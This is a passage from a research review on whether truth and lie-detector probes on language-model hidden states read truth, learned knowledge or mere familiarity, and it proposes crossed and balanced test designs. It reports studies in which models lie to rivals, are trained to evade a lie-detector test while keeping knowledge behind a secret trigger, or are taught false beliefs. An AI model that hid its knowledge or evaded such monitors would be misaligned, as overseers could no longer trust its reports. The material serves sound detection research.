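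The choice of wrong answers also limits what verification can show. Davidson and colleagues found that training had not made the models accept false claims such as that Hoibalbali cures malaria, so the drug's name alone was not enough for a "yes". But a model already knows a lot about malaria, which makes the claim easier to reject. The researchers avoided asking whether an invented drug cures a different invented disease, because they thought the question had no definite answer. They therefore had no equivalent of the recombined pair "tiger–coat", in which both halves are equally familiar. A model could also have accepted the correct pairs because the two names had appeared together, without learning that one cures the other.

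*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* used recombined pairs, but with facts placed in the prompt instead of the training data. Each fact put a person in a location. As each person and location appeared in more facts, up to 20, the models still accepted nearly all the studied pairs but also accepted more of the recombined ones. Familiarity with the separate words may have contributed to this, but the extra competing facts in the prompt could also have confused the models.

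### Old answers after an update

In the last part of their experiment, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer to each fact in all its training sentences and continued training. The models then gave the new answer when asked for it, but said "yes" to both the new and old answers when asked to verify them.

This looks like a failed exclusion test. The old answer is like a word from Jacoby's first set, because the model has seen it but should now reject it. A "yes" to the old answer counts towards $E$. Since $E = F(1-R)$, $F$ must be at least $E$, and $R$ can be at most $1-E$. For example, if a model accepted 90% of the old answers, $F$ would be at least 0.9, and the model would have recollected at most 10% of the replacements.

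The real values of $R$ and $F$ are unknown, because Davidson and colleagues plotted the acceptance rates for the update without listing them and ran no inclusion test, such as asking whether each answer had ever been correct. If the inclusion rate in the example were 95%, $R$ would be 0.05 and $F$ about 0.95.

A serious objection to calling this a failure is that the training text never stated that the old answers had lapsed. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that real updates seldom come with an explicit correction either. In their example, both answers could be right, because a disease can have two cures. Answering "yes" to both may therefore reflect everything the model has learned. The exclusion reading is more convincing for facts that allow only one answer, such as a date of birth, and would be stronger still if the training text stated that the old answer was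 wrong.

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same effect in commercial models, using the weekly US song chart as a natural series of updates. They asked the models whether a song had held a particular rank in a particular week. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models were worse at rejecting songs that had held that rank a few weeks earlier or later than at rejecting random songs from the top ten. The difference was largest for songs one week away. Songs from nearby weeks are good lures because they did hold that rank, but on a different date. However, the models may have known roughly when each song held the rank without knowing the exact week, which would be imprecise knowledge rather than familiarity alone.

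### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

If a model can still recognize a fact that it can no longer recall, some of its wrong answers may concern facts it has learned. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* estimates how common these errors are by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers could not control what the models saw in training, so they tested whether each model could reproduce a fact in its original setting. They gave the model the text leading up to the answer, typically about 100 words, and set it two tasks, completing the sentence and answering a question about it. They sampled eight responses to each task and called a fact "encoded" if more than half of the gradable responses to either task were correct.

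They called a fact "known" only if a model could also recall it without this help. The model had to pass the same threshold on all four questions about the fact, two in each direction. For the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, for example, it had to name the club when given the band and the band when given the club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without extended reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Even with reasoning, more than 70% of GPT-5.2's failures were on facts it had encoded. A detector that recognised only facts the model had never learned would therefore miss most of these failures.

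The definitions exaggerate the gap between encoding and knowing, because a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tasks but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four questions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each task or question, independently of the others. It would encode $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$ of facts but know only $0.9^4 = 66\%$, even though all the tasks and questions were equally hard. Real results are not independent, since a model that passes one question about a fact will often pass the others, so the distortion is probably smaller. Still, the gap does not directly measure how many memories are hard to reach.

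The comparison between directions is less vulnerable to this problem. GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts when the question ran in the same direction as the original text and 74% when it was reversed. But in multiple-choice tests, nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions. The researchers conclude that models learn the link in both directions but have trouble retrieving it in reverse.

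Association strength would explain the result just as well. A link between Oasis and the Boardwalk has no direction, so it could help a model choose the right option whichever of the two the question names. The researchers used wrong options of the same type and with a similar theme, but did not match them for how strongly the model associated them with the question.

Results from extended reasoning give some evidence that "encoded" means more than "easy to guess from the context". Models designed for such reasoning used it to recover 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts that were not encoded. This difference could also arise because encoded facts are easier to work out from related knowledge, although the researchers chose simple facts to make this less likely.

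### Hidden states after controlled training

Orhan measured output probabilities, and the other studies so far in this section measured answers or their probabilities. A probe could separate the old answer from the new one even if the model accepted both, so behaviour alone doesn't show what a probe would read.

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, examined hidden states directly. They took questions and answers about 16,000 historical figures and replaced each name with a random string such as "sjdhf", so that Llama 3.2 1B could not recognise anyone from its original training. They then split the figures into six groups and trained the model on the questions and answers for each group, one after another.

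A linear probe could tell people in the first group from people in the last with about 90% accuracy, even for people who were not in the probe's training data. The test prompts asked only what a name meant, so they contained no statement for the probe to judge. When the researchers gave one group 15 passes through the data instead of five, the model's hidden states for that group moved further towards the "recent" end, so the signal also reflected the amount of training. A direction that separated seen from unseen names also put the groups in order, which suggests that the signals for known and unknown names may be part of a more detailed record.

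Because the model's exposure to each person is known, this is good evidence that hidden states contain something close to subject familiarity. The trace of a particular question was much weaker. In another version, every person appeared in both of two training stages, but with different questions in each. A probe identified which stage a question came from only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That signal disappeared after further training on all the data mixed together, while the signal for people remained at about 63% after 30 extra passes.

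The model may have learned the individual facts despite the weak result. The probe had to detect when the model had seen a question, and a model can learn someone's birthplace without keeping a record of when it learned it. But an exclusion test depends on that record. If models keep little trace of which answer came later, that may help explain why Davidson and colleagues' models accepted both answers.

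In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested truth probes on models they had taught false facts. One false fact was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, instead of the actual 350°F. For each false fact, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on ordinary web text mixed with 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that presented the fact as true. They then trained a probe on true and false statements about general knowledge and applied it to the false fact and the true fact it replaced.

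For most facts, the probe now classified the false statement as true and the original as false, so it followed what the model had been taught rather than the truth. The exceptions were mostly claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Most of the experiments with controlled statements could not distinguish between a probe that follows what the model was taught and one that follows the truth.

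This result is harder to interpret as evidence against the idea that probes read association strength. The documents linked cakes with 450°F thousands of times, so a probe that read association would also score the false statement highly. It is less obvious why such a probe would reject 350°F, which appeared in the model's original training data. The new training may have weakened the old link, or the detailed documents may have made it clear that the old figure was wrong, which the bare replacements in Davidson and colleagues' experiment did not do.

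Slocum and colleagues used a system prompt to tell the trained models that they had just been taught something false and should answer from common sense. The models still accepted the false facts in their answers only slightly less often than before.

A persuasive system prompt, without any training, also reversed the probe's classifications. Models given only the prompt often abandoned the claim when challenged, while the trained models usually maintained it. A probe's classification can therefore change without any change in what the model has stored, much as probes classify statements as true when they are true only within a story.

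The researchers also looked for any direction that separated the false facts they had taught from true ones. They taught 20 false and 20 true facts to a smaller Llama model and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all the plausible ones about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of five about earlier events. The probes may have partly detected style, because the artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and one probe relied partly on features that respond to how normal a text is.

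### The concealed information test

Police use the Concealed Information Test on suspects who deny knowing about a crime. An examiner presents a detail of the crime, such as the stolen item, among plausible alternatives and measures whether the suspect's body responds more strongly to the real one. The test detects recognition but not where it came from, so an innocent person who read about the stolen item in a newspaper might respond too.

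Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts this test to hidden states. A model reads a multiple-choice question, and the method records the hidden state $h$ at the end of each option. On questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, the method calculates the direction

$$w = \text{average of } \left(h_{\text{correct}} - \bar{h}_{\text{wrong}}\right),$$

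where $\bar{h}_{\text{wrong}}$ is the mean hidden state of the wrong options. For a new question, the option with the largest $w \cdot h$ is the one that the model is judged to recognise.

Dingeto then instructed eight models from five families to contradict what they knew. The method still picked out the correct option with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87. On questions whose answers the models did not know, it scored 0.28 to 0.40, compared with 0.25 for guessing. Adding the direction to the hidden states of a wrong option made Gemma 2 9B choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. So the model can use the signal, but Dingeto did not establish that the signal is necessary.

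Ranking options within a question, as Gekhman and colleagues did, removes subject familiarity but not association strength. This problem appears in a free-form version of the test on TriviaQA, where a probe chose the correct answer from a model's own samples 74% of the time and a method that used only the text of the question and candidates did so 68% of the time. Dingeto explains that the right answer to a factual question is also usually the most relevant one. In a multiple-choice test, text alone scored 0.30 and hidden states scored 0.82, so the wording of the options gave few clues to the answer. But text alone may not reveal the associations that a model has learned.

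In the most informative test, Dingeto removed knowledge through unlearning, which is further training intended to make a model lose hazardous knowledge, in this case about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. On Gemma 2 9B, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.49), compared with 0.35 for questions whose answers the model had never known. The score stayed near 0.9 in two models that other researchers had altered to withhold their knowledge without losing it.

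This drop probably means that unlearning disrupted both the facts and the associations, rather than removing one and leaving the other. The correct option is usually strongly associated with the question, so if that association had survived intact, the score should have stayed above the level for unknown questions. The method also pushes the hidden states for an unwanted topic away from their normal values, which would affect anything the model had learned about it. When Dingeto targeted only cybersecurity, the damage spread to other topics, and the biology score fell from 0.91 to 0.68 and the chemistry score from 0.76 to 0.51.

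The drop doesn't prove that the knowledge has gone from the model's weights either. Other researchers have used a little further training to recover much of what models had apparently unlearned. Dingeto also trained a model to evade the test. The model's score fell to 0.34, close to the level for unknown questions, but it still answered 71% of the questions correctly when given a secret trigger. A low score means that the signal is missing where the probe measures it. Dingeto accepts that the test can't distinguish knowledge a model has lost from knowledge it never had.

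### What recognition establishes

These experiments give strong evidence that models can recognise things they can't produce, and that training can create or remove a trace of this recognition in hidden states. Whether a test can show that a model recognises a fact, rather than something merely familiar, depends on the wrong items it includes.

| Study | Exposure controlled? | What the researchers measured | Hardest wrong item |
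|---|---|---|---|
| Orhan | yes | output probabilities | the same sentence with one synonym |
| Davidson and colleagues | yes, for the invented facts | answers | the answer before an update |
| *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* | no | answers | a similar option in a multiple-choice test |
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | yes | mainly hidden states | none, because the probe judged timing |
| Slocum and colleagues | yes, for the taught facts | answers and hidden states | the true fact that training replaced |
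| Dingeto | only by unlearning | mainly hidden states | a wrong option in a multiple-choice test |

None of these experiments taught a model two different relations equally often, for example that the drug Hoibalbali cures one disease and causes another, and then asked whether the drug cures the second disease. Both diseases would be equally familiar and equally linked to the drug, so the model would have to know which relation holds to answer correctly.

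## How to test whether a given probe reads familiarity

Training sets for probes rarely contain cases like a drug that cures one disease and causes another. A researcher therefore has to find out what a trained probe reads by testing it on true statements that lack the properties that usually accompany truth, and on false statements that have them.

### When two labels coincide

Suppose every true statement in a training set joins strongly associated words, like Obama and Honolulu, and every false one joins weakly associated words, like Obama and Lisbon. Let $y_i$ be 1 if statement $i$ is true and 0 if not, and let $z_i$ be 1 if its subject and object are strongly associated. Training finds the weights that minimise the total error

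$$L(w,b)=\sum_i \ell(w\cdot h_i+b,\;y_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for a score that doesn't match its label. Since $y_i=z_i$ for every statement, putting $z_i$ in place of $y_i$ leaves the sum unchanged. Someone training a truth probe and someone training an association probe would get the same weights. Testing on new statements of the same kind would not reveal the difference either.

If a test contains only strongly associated falsehoods and weakly associated truths, the truth and association labels always disagree. A probe that ranks a pair correctly for truth therefore ranks it wrongly for association, so its two AUROCs sum to 1. For example, a probe that scores 0.2 as a truth detector scores 0.8 as an association detector.

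*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) makes this argument about lie detectors and tests it with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. Gemma-2-9B was rewarded in training for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite, and it then lied to rivals every time. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the task calls for are always the same. A last-layer probe trained only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same hidden states.

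The second probe shows that the model still represented the truth, although the score of 0.006 could suggest otherwise. But the second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole difference. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may have read a retained copy of it.

The training labels don't determine which property a probe follows. Jayabahu also compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one trained on the prompt under test and one on a reference prompt. Both classified held-out ally trials perfectly, yet they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

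Published lie detectors have the same weakness. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests them on cases where the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it. For example, the model is asked to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and its answer is either "(13)" or "[11]". On Llama 3.3 70B, the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39, except for one whose scores tended to be reversed on other tests too. The low-scoring probes had apparently learned to detect compliance with instructions, which usually goes with honesty.

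### Control tasks

An older method checks for a related problem, that a probe memorises answers instead of finding them in the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech. They then gave each word a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe on those labels. A probe could do well on this control task only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its slightly higher score on the real task was weaker evidence that it found parts of speech in the hidden states.

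*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that suits familiarity better. Its probes predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will work when copied elsewhere, and early states work more often. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The real probes beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were reading more than position.

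A researcher could train a control probe on true and false labels shuffled among subjects of similar popularity. The control probe could still learn that answers about famous people are more often right, so any advantage of the real probe would have to come from something other than popularity. That advantage could come from association strength, which hidden states also carry, and separating association from truth requires different test statements.

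### Measure the model first

Page views are a convenient measure of subject familiarity, but they don't suit every model. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) trained probes to separate well-known Polish people and places from invented ones, then compared the scores with Polish Wikipedia page views. The average correlation was 0.57 for Bielik-11B, a model built for Polish, but only 0.09 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.11 for Qwen3-14B. Bands based on page views would have been a poor measure of familiarity for Gemma and Qwen.

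Invented names give a reliable zero point for familiarity, as long as they don't look odd. Brzezinka matched invented names to real ones by number of tokens, and Dies and colleagues matched theirs by how often pairs of letters occur. Without such matching, a probe can detect strange spelling instead of an unfamiliar subject.

The best measure of association is a count from the training data. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counts how often subjects and objects occur together in the text behind the OLMo models and GPT-J. For models with private training data, the model's own probabilities can provide a rough substitute:

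$$a(s,o)=\log P(o\mid \text{prompt naming } s)-\log P(o\mid \text{same prompt, no name}).$$

The prompt should not mention the relation under test. A prompt that hints at birth would measure part of the model's knowledge along with the association. The prompt could be "A city often mentioned together with Barack Obama is", averaged with several other wordings. Subtracting the second term keeps New York from looking strongly linked to everyone.

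A test of knowledge must be one the model cannot pass by association alone. For example, the model could choose Obama's birthplace from several cities, with at least one wrong option linked to him as strongly as Honolulu is. A fact would count as learned if the model chose correctly across nearly all wordings of the question, and as unlearned if it did no better than chance. Facts in between are best left out. If the test used only free recall, facts the model can recognise but not produce would be wrongly counted as unlearned.

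### Build statements that cross the properties

Lu (2026) used a crossed design in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*. Four models answered mathematics and film questions, then judged whether their own answers were correct. Lu computed a direction from correctness labels in one subject area and tested it in the other, using cases where the model's judgement was confident and wrong. In all eight comparisons, the direction ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected, the reverse of what it should have done. AUROCs for this reversed order ranged from 0.567 to 0.874.

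The direction tracked something closer to the model's own opinion than to correctness. Lu notes that this opinion could itself depend on familiarity or fluency, so the design would need another split to show which.

The essential comparison for familiarity keeps the subject fixed and changes the object. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) does this with 37 relations that nearly always have a single answer, pairing each subject with its own object and with one borrowed from another subject. The single answer matters because a borrowed object could otherwise be true, as it could if the relation were a city where someone has lived. Most of the borrowed objects are only weakly associated with the subject, though, so a test of familiarity also needs false objects that are strongly associated with it, in some pairs more strongly than the true object is. A probe that reads only association would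 score below 0.5 on those pairs.

Spelling can spoil such a set by revealing the answer, as it does for two of the test relations in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. One of them is a person's given name, which the full name usually contains.

Separating knowledge from truth requires falsehoods that the model has learned as facts. A falsehood belongs in this group only if the model asserts it in answer to a neutral question. Old scientific errors may not qualify, because the model has usually also read that they were wrong. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) includes falsehoods that people once believed. A probe that separated these from ordinary falsehoods had a direction nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's, so the two kinds of falsehood differ inside the model, but this doesn't show that the model learned the old beliefs as facts.

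### Keep subjects and relations apart, then try simple baselines

If a person such as Obama appears in both the training and test data, a probe can use what it learned about him. Tong and colleagues checked this with questions about scientists. With Llama, a neural-network probe had an AUROC of 0.765 when no scientist appeared in both sets and 0.904 when the questions were split at random. The two evaluations also differed in another way, so shared scientists may not explain the whole gap.

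Leaks between the training and test sets can also lower a score. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a random split separated pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels, putting one in the training set and the other in the test set. Accuracy was 0.244, compared with 0.56 when both members of each pair stayed in the same set.

Holding out subjects from the probe's training data rules out recognition of individual people, and holding out relations also rules out a probe that has only learned which cities are common birthplaces. A lower score on new relations is harder to interpret, because the model may represent different relations in different ways.

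The first baseline should use only the popularity of the subject, the second only the probability of the text, and the third only surface features such as length. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that surface features alone predict the labels of HaluEval QA, a common hallucination benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.973. A probe's score of 0.95 on that benchmark is therefore very little evidence that it reads anything beyond surface features.

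If a probe beats a baseline on ordinary data, that is only weak evidence that it ignores the cue the baseline uses. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this more directly by giving the model worked examples in which a scoring rule rewarded false answers. This made the next false answer more probable than the true one. One probe's score fell to 0.399, while three others stayed above 0.98.

### Score the contrasts separately

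The test requires a separate AUROC for each contrast, all from the same probe with its weights fixed. Training a new probe for each contrast would show what information is available in the hidden states, but not what the original probe reads. Jayabahu's pair of probes shows how much the two results can differ.

Plotting a separate ROC curve for each band of familiarity can then help show whether the pooled curve mixed easy and hard subjects. Bands that are too wide still mix famous and obscure people, while narrow ones may contain too few statements to measure a slope.

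### Teach the model facts with balanced exposure

True and false statements about real things never match perfectly in how strongly their words are associated. A researcher can get a much closer match by inventing two drugs and two diseases and training the model equally often on four facts: drug 1 cures disease A and causes disease B, while drug 2 cures B and causes A. Swapping "cures" and "causes" gives four false statements.

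| Drug | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| Drug 1 | "cures" is true, "causes" is false | "causes" is true, "cures" is false |
| Drug 2 | "causes" is true, "cures" is false | "cures" is true, "causes" is false |

Suppose a probe's score, before the step that squeezes it between 0 and 1, is a sum of contributions from the separate words and from pairs of them:

$$s = f(\text{drug}) + g(\text{disease}) + k(\text{verb}) + p(\text{drug, disease}) + q(\text{drug, verb}) + r(\text{verb, disease}).$$

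Every word and every pair appears equally often in the true and false statements, so a score that only adds up their familiarity has the same average for both. A clearly higher average for the true statements has to depend on all three parts of a statement together, as knowledge of a fact does. The probe's training data should include none of these drugs. If the averages are the same, the researcher must also check that the model learned the facts, because the probe can't detect knowledge the model doesn't have.

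This can be followed by an exclusion test, based on the logic of Jacoby's process dissociation. New documents state plainly that drug 1 does not cure A. The old claim remains familiar, but a probe that reads knowledge should now score it low. If the model still accepts the old claim, however, as happened in Davidson and colleagues' experiment, a high score may correctly reflect what the model has learned.

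Teaching a model false facts about real subjects can separate knowledge from truth, provided the researcher also teaches it true facts in the same way. When Slocum and colleagues left such true facts out of their probes' training data, the probes detected more of the taught falsehoods about events before the model's knowledge cut-off, possibly by using traces of the teaching itself.

### A hypothetical example

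The next table describes a hypothetical probe tested on six groups of birthplace statements. A pure reader of a property gives an average score of 0.9 when that property is present or strong and 0.1 when it is absent or weak. The last column contains invented results.

| Type of statement | Subject familiarity | Association | Knowledge | Truth | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned fact (Obama, Honolulu) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.88 |
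| Associated falsehood (Obama, Chicago) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.66 |
| Unassociated falsehood (Obama, Lisbon) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| Unlearned truth (Brenda Johnston, her real birthplace) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.17 |
| Falsehood about an obscure person (Johnston, Lisbon) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Learned misconception (a celebrity, a false birthplace the model accepts) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.84 |

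A probe that read only one property would not produce these results. Compared with the claim that pairs Johnston with Lisbon, a claim about a famous subject scores 0.07 higher, and adding a strong association raises the score by another 0.44. The learned fact scores 0.22 above that. This last increase could reflect knowledge or truth, but the misconception scores almost as high as the learned fact, and Johnston's real birthplace scores hardly higher than Lisbon. The probe seems to read mostly association and some knowledge, with little sign that it reads truth.

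These averages depend on how the probe's scores are scaled, so the AUROCs matter more. Suppose the probe separates learned facts from unassociated falsehoods with an AUROC of 0.97, but from associated falsehoods with only 0.70. The 0.70 could partly reflect association, since Honolulu may be more strongly linked to Obama than Chicago is. To check, the researcher repeats the second comparison with new people, each linked more strongly to the false city than to the true one, and gets 0.60. If the drop is real, association explains part of the 0.70. An AUROC still above 0.5 would mean that the measured association doesn't explain all of it.

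### How many statements

For $n$ true and $n$ false statements, a standard approximation for the sampling error of an AUROC of $A$ is

$$\mathrm{SE}^2\approx\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{A}{2-A}+\frac{2A^2}{1+A}-2A^2\right).$$

The expression in brackets is 0.159 for an AUROC of 0.60 and 0.135 for 0.70. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two separate test sets, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs

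$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.159+0.135)}{(0.70-0.60)^2}\approx 230$$

true and 230 false statements in each set. Cheang and colleagues used 200 of each, which would give about a 74% chance on a single split.

The formula assumes independent statements. If each person appears in four statements of the same kind and the scores for one person have a correlation of 0.3, the required sample size rises by a factor of about $1+3\times0.3=1.9$, to roughly 440. Comparing the two AUROCs within each of three familiarity bands triples the total. Crossed designs can easily have too few examples in their rarest group. Two of Lu's test sets had only 13 and 4 correct answers that the model rejected, and the results for them were inconclusive.

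### Whether human categories fit a transformer

Psychologists distinguished familiarity from recollection to describe how people remember particular events. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, may have no separate process for recollecting its training text. Its knowledge of a fact may be just a more specific association, one that links the object to the subject and relation together. If so, knowledge and association differ only in degree, and the recollection parameter of a dual-process fit may not correspond to anything in the model.

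This is a good reason not to treat ROC parameters as evidence of two processes. It is a much weaker objection to the contrasts, which compare a probe's scores on statements that differ in a known way. If a probe scores Chicago almost as high as Honolulu, a warning system built on it will miss that error whatever happens inside the transformer. The balanced drug test also makes sense if knowledge is only a specific kind of association, because it measures whether the score depends on the whole fact.

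A more serious limit is that the probe may read something other than the four properties. On Gemma 4, one lie detector scored nearly perfectly on all three tests that von Klinski and colleagues designed to expose false cues, but it scored 0.171 when the model was told to play someone with false beliefs. They also trained a new probe on examples that separated truth from compliance and likelihood. It scored 0.976 on the role-play test with Llama 3.3 70B, but they expect that other cues could still mislead it.

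### What each result allows

The claims in the table apply to the tested model, layer and kinds of statement. The later rows apply only if the researcher held out subjects and relations and simple baselines did not explain the score.

| Outcome | Strongest claim it allows |
|---|---|
| High AUROC on an ordinary test set only | The probe predicts the labels on similar data. |
| A popularity, likelihood or surface baseline does as well | The score is no evidence that the probe reads anything more than that baseline. |
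| The probe separates true statements from unassociated falsehoods about the same subjects, but not from associated ones | Subject familiarity alone does not explain the score. Association strength could. |
| It separates associated falsehoods, but falls below 0.5 when the false object has the stronger link | Association strength probably explains most of the score. |
| It stays clearly above 0.5 even then | The measured association does not explain the whole score. |
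| It passes the balanced test on taught facts | It reads something that depends on subject, relation and object together, as knowledge would. |
| It also scores learned misconceptions as high as learned truths | It follows what the model has learned, whether or not that is true. |
| It scores learned misconceptions low and unlearned truths high | It tracks truth beyond the measured knowledge, if a search for leaks and labelling errors finds nothing. |
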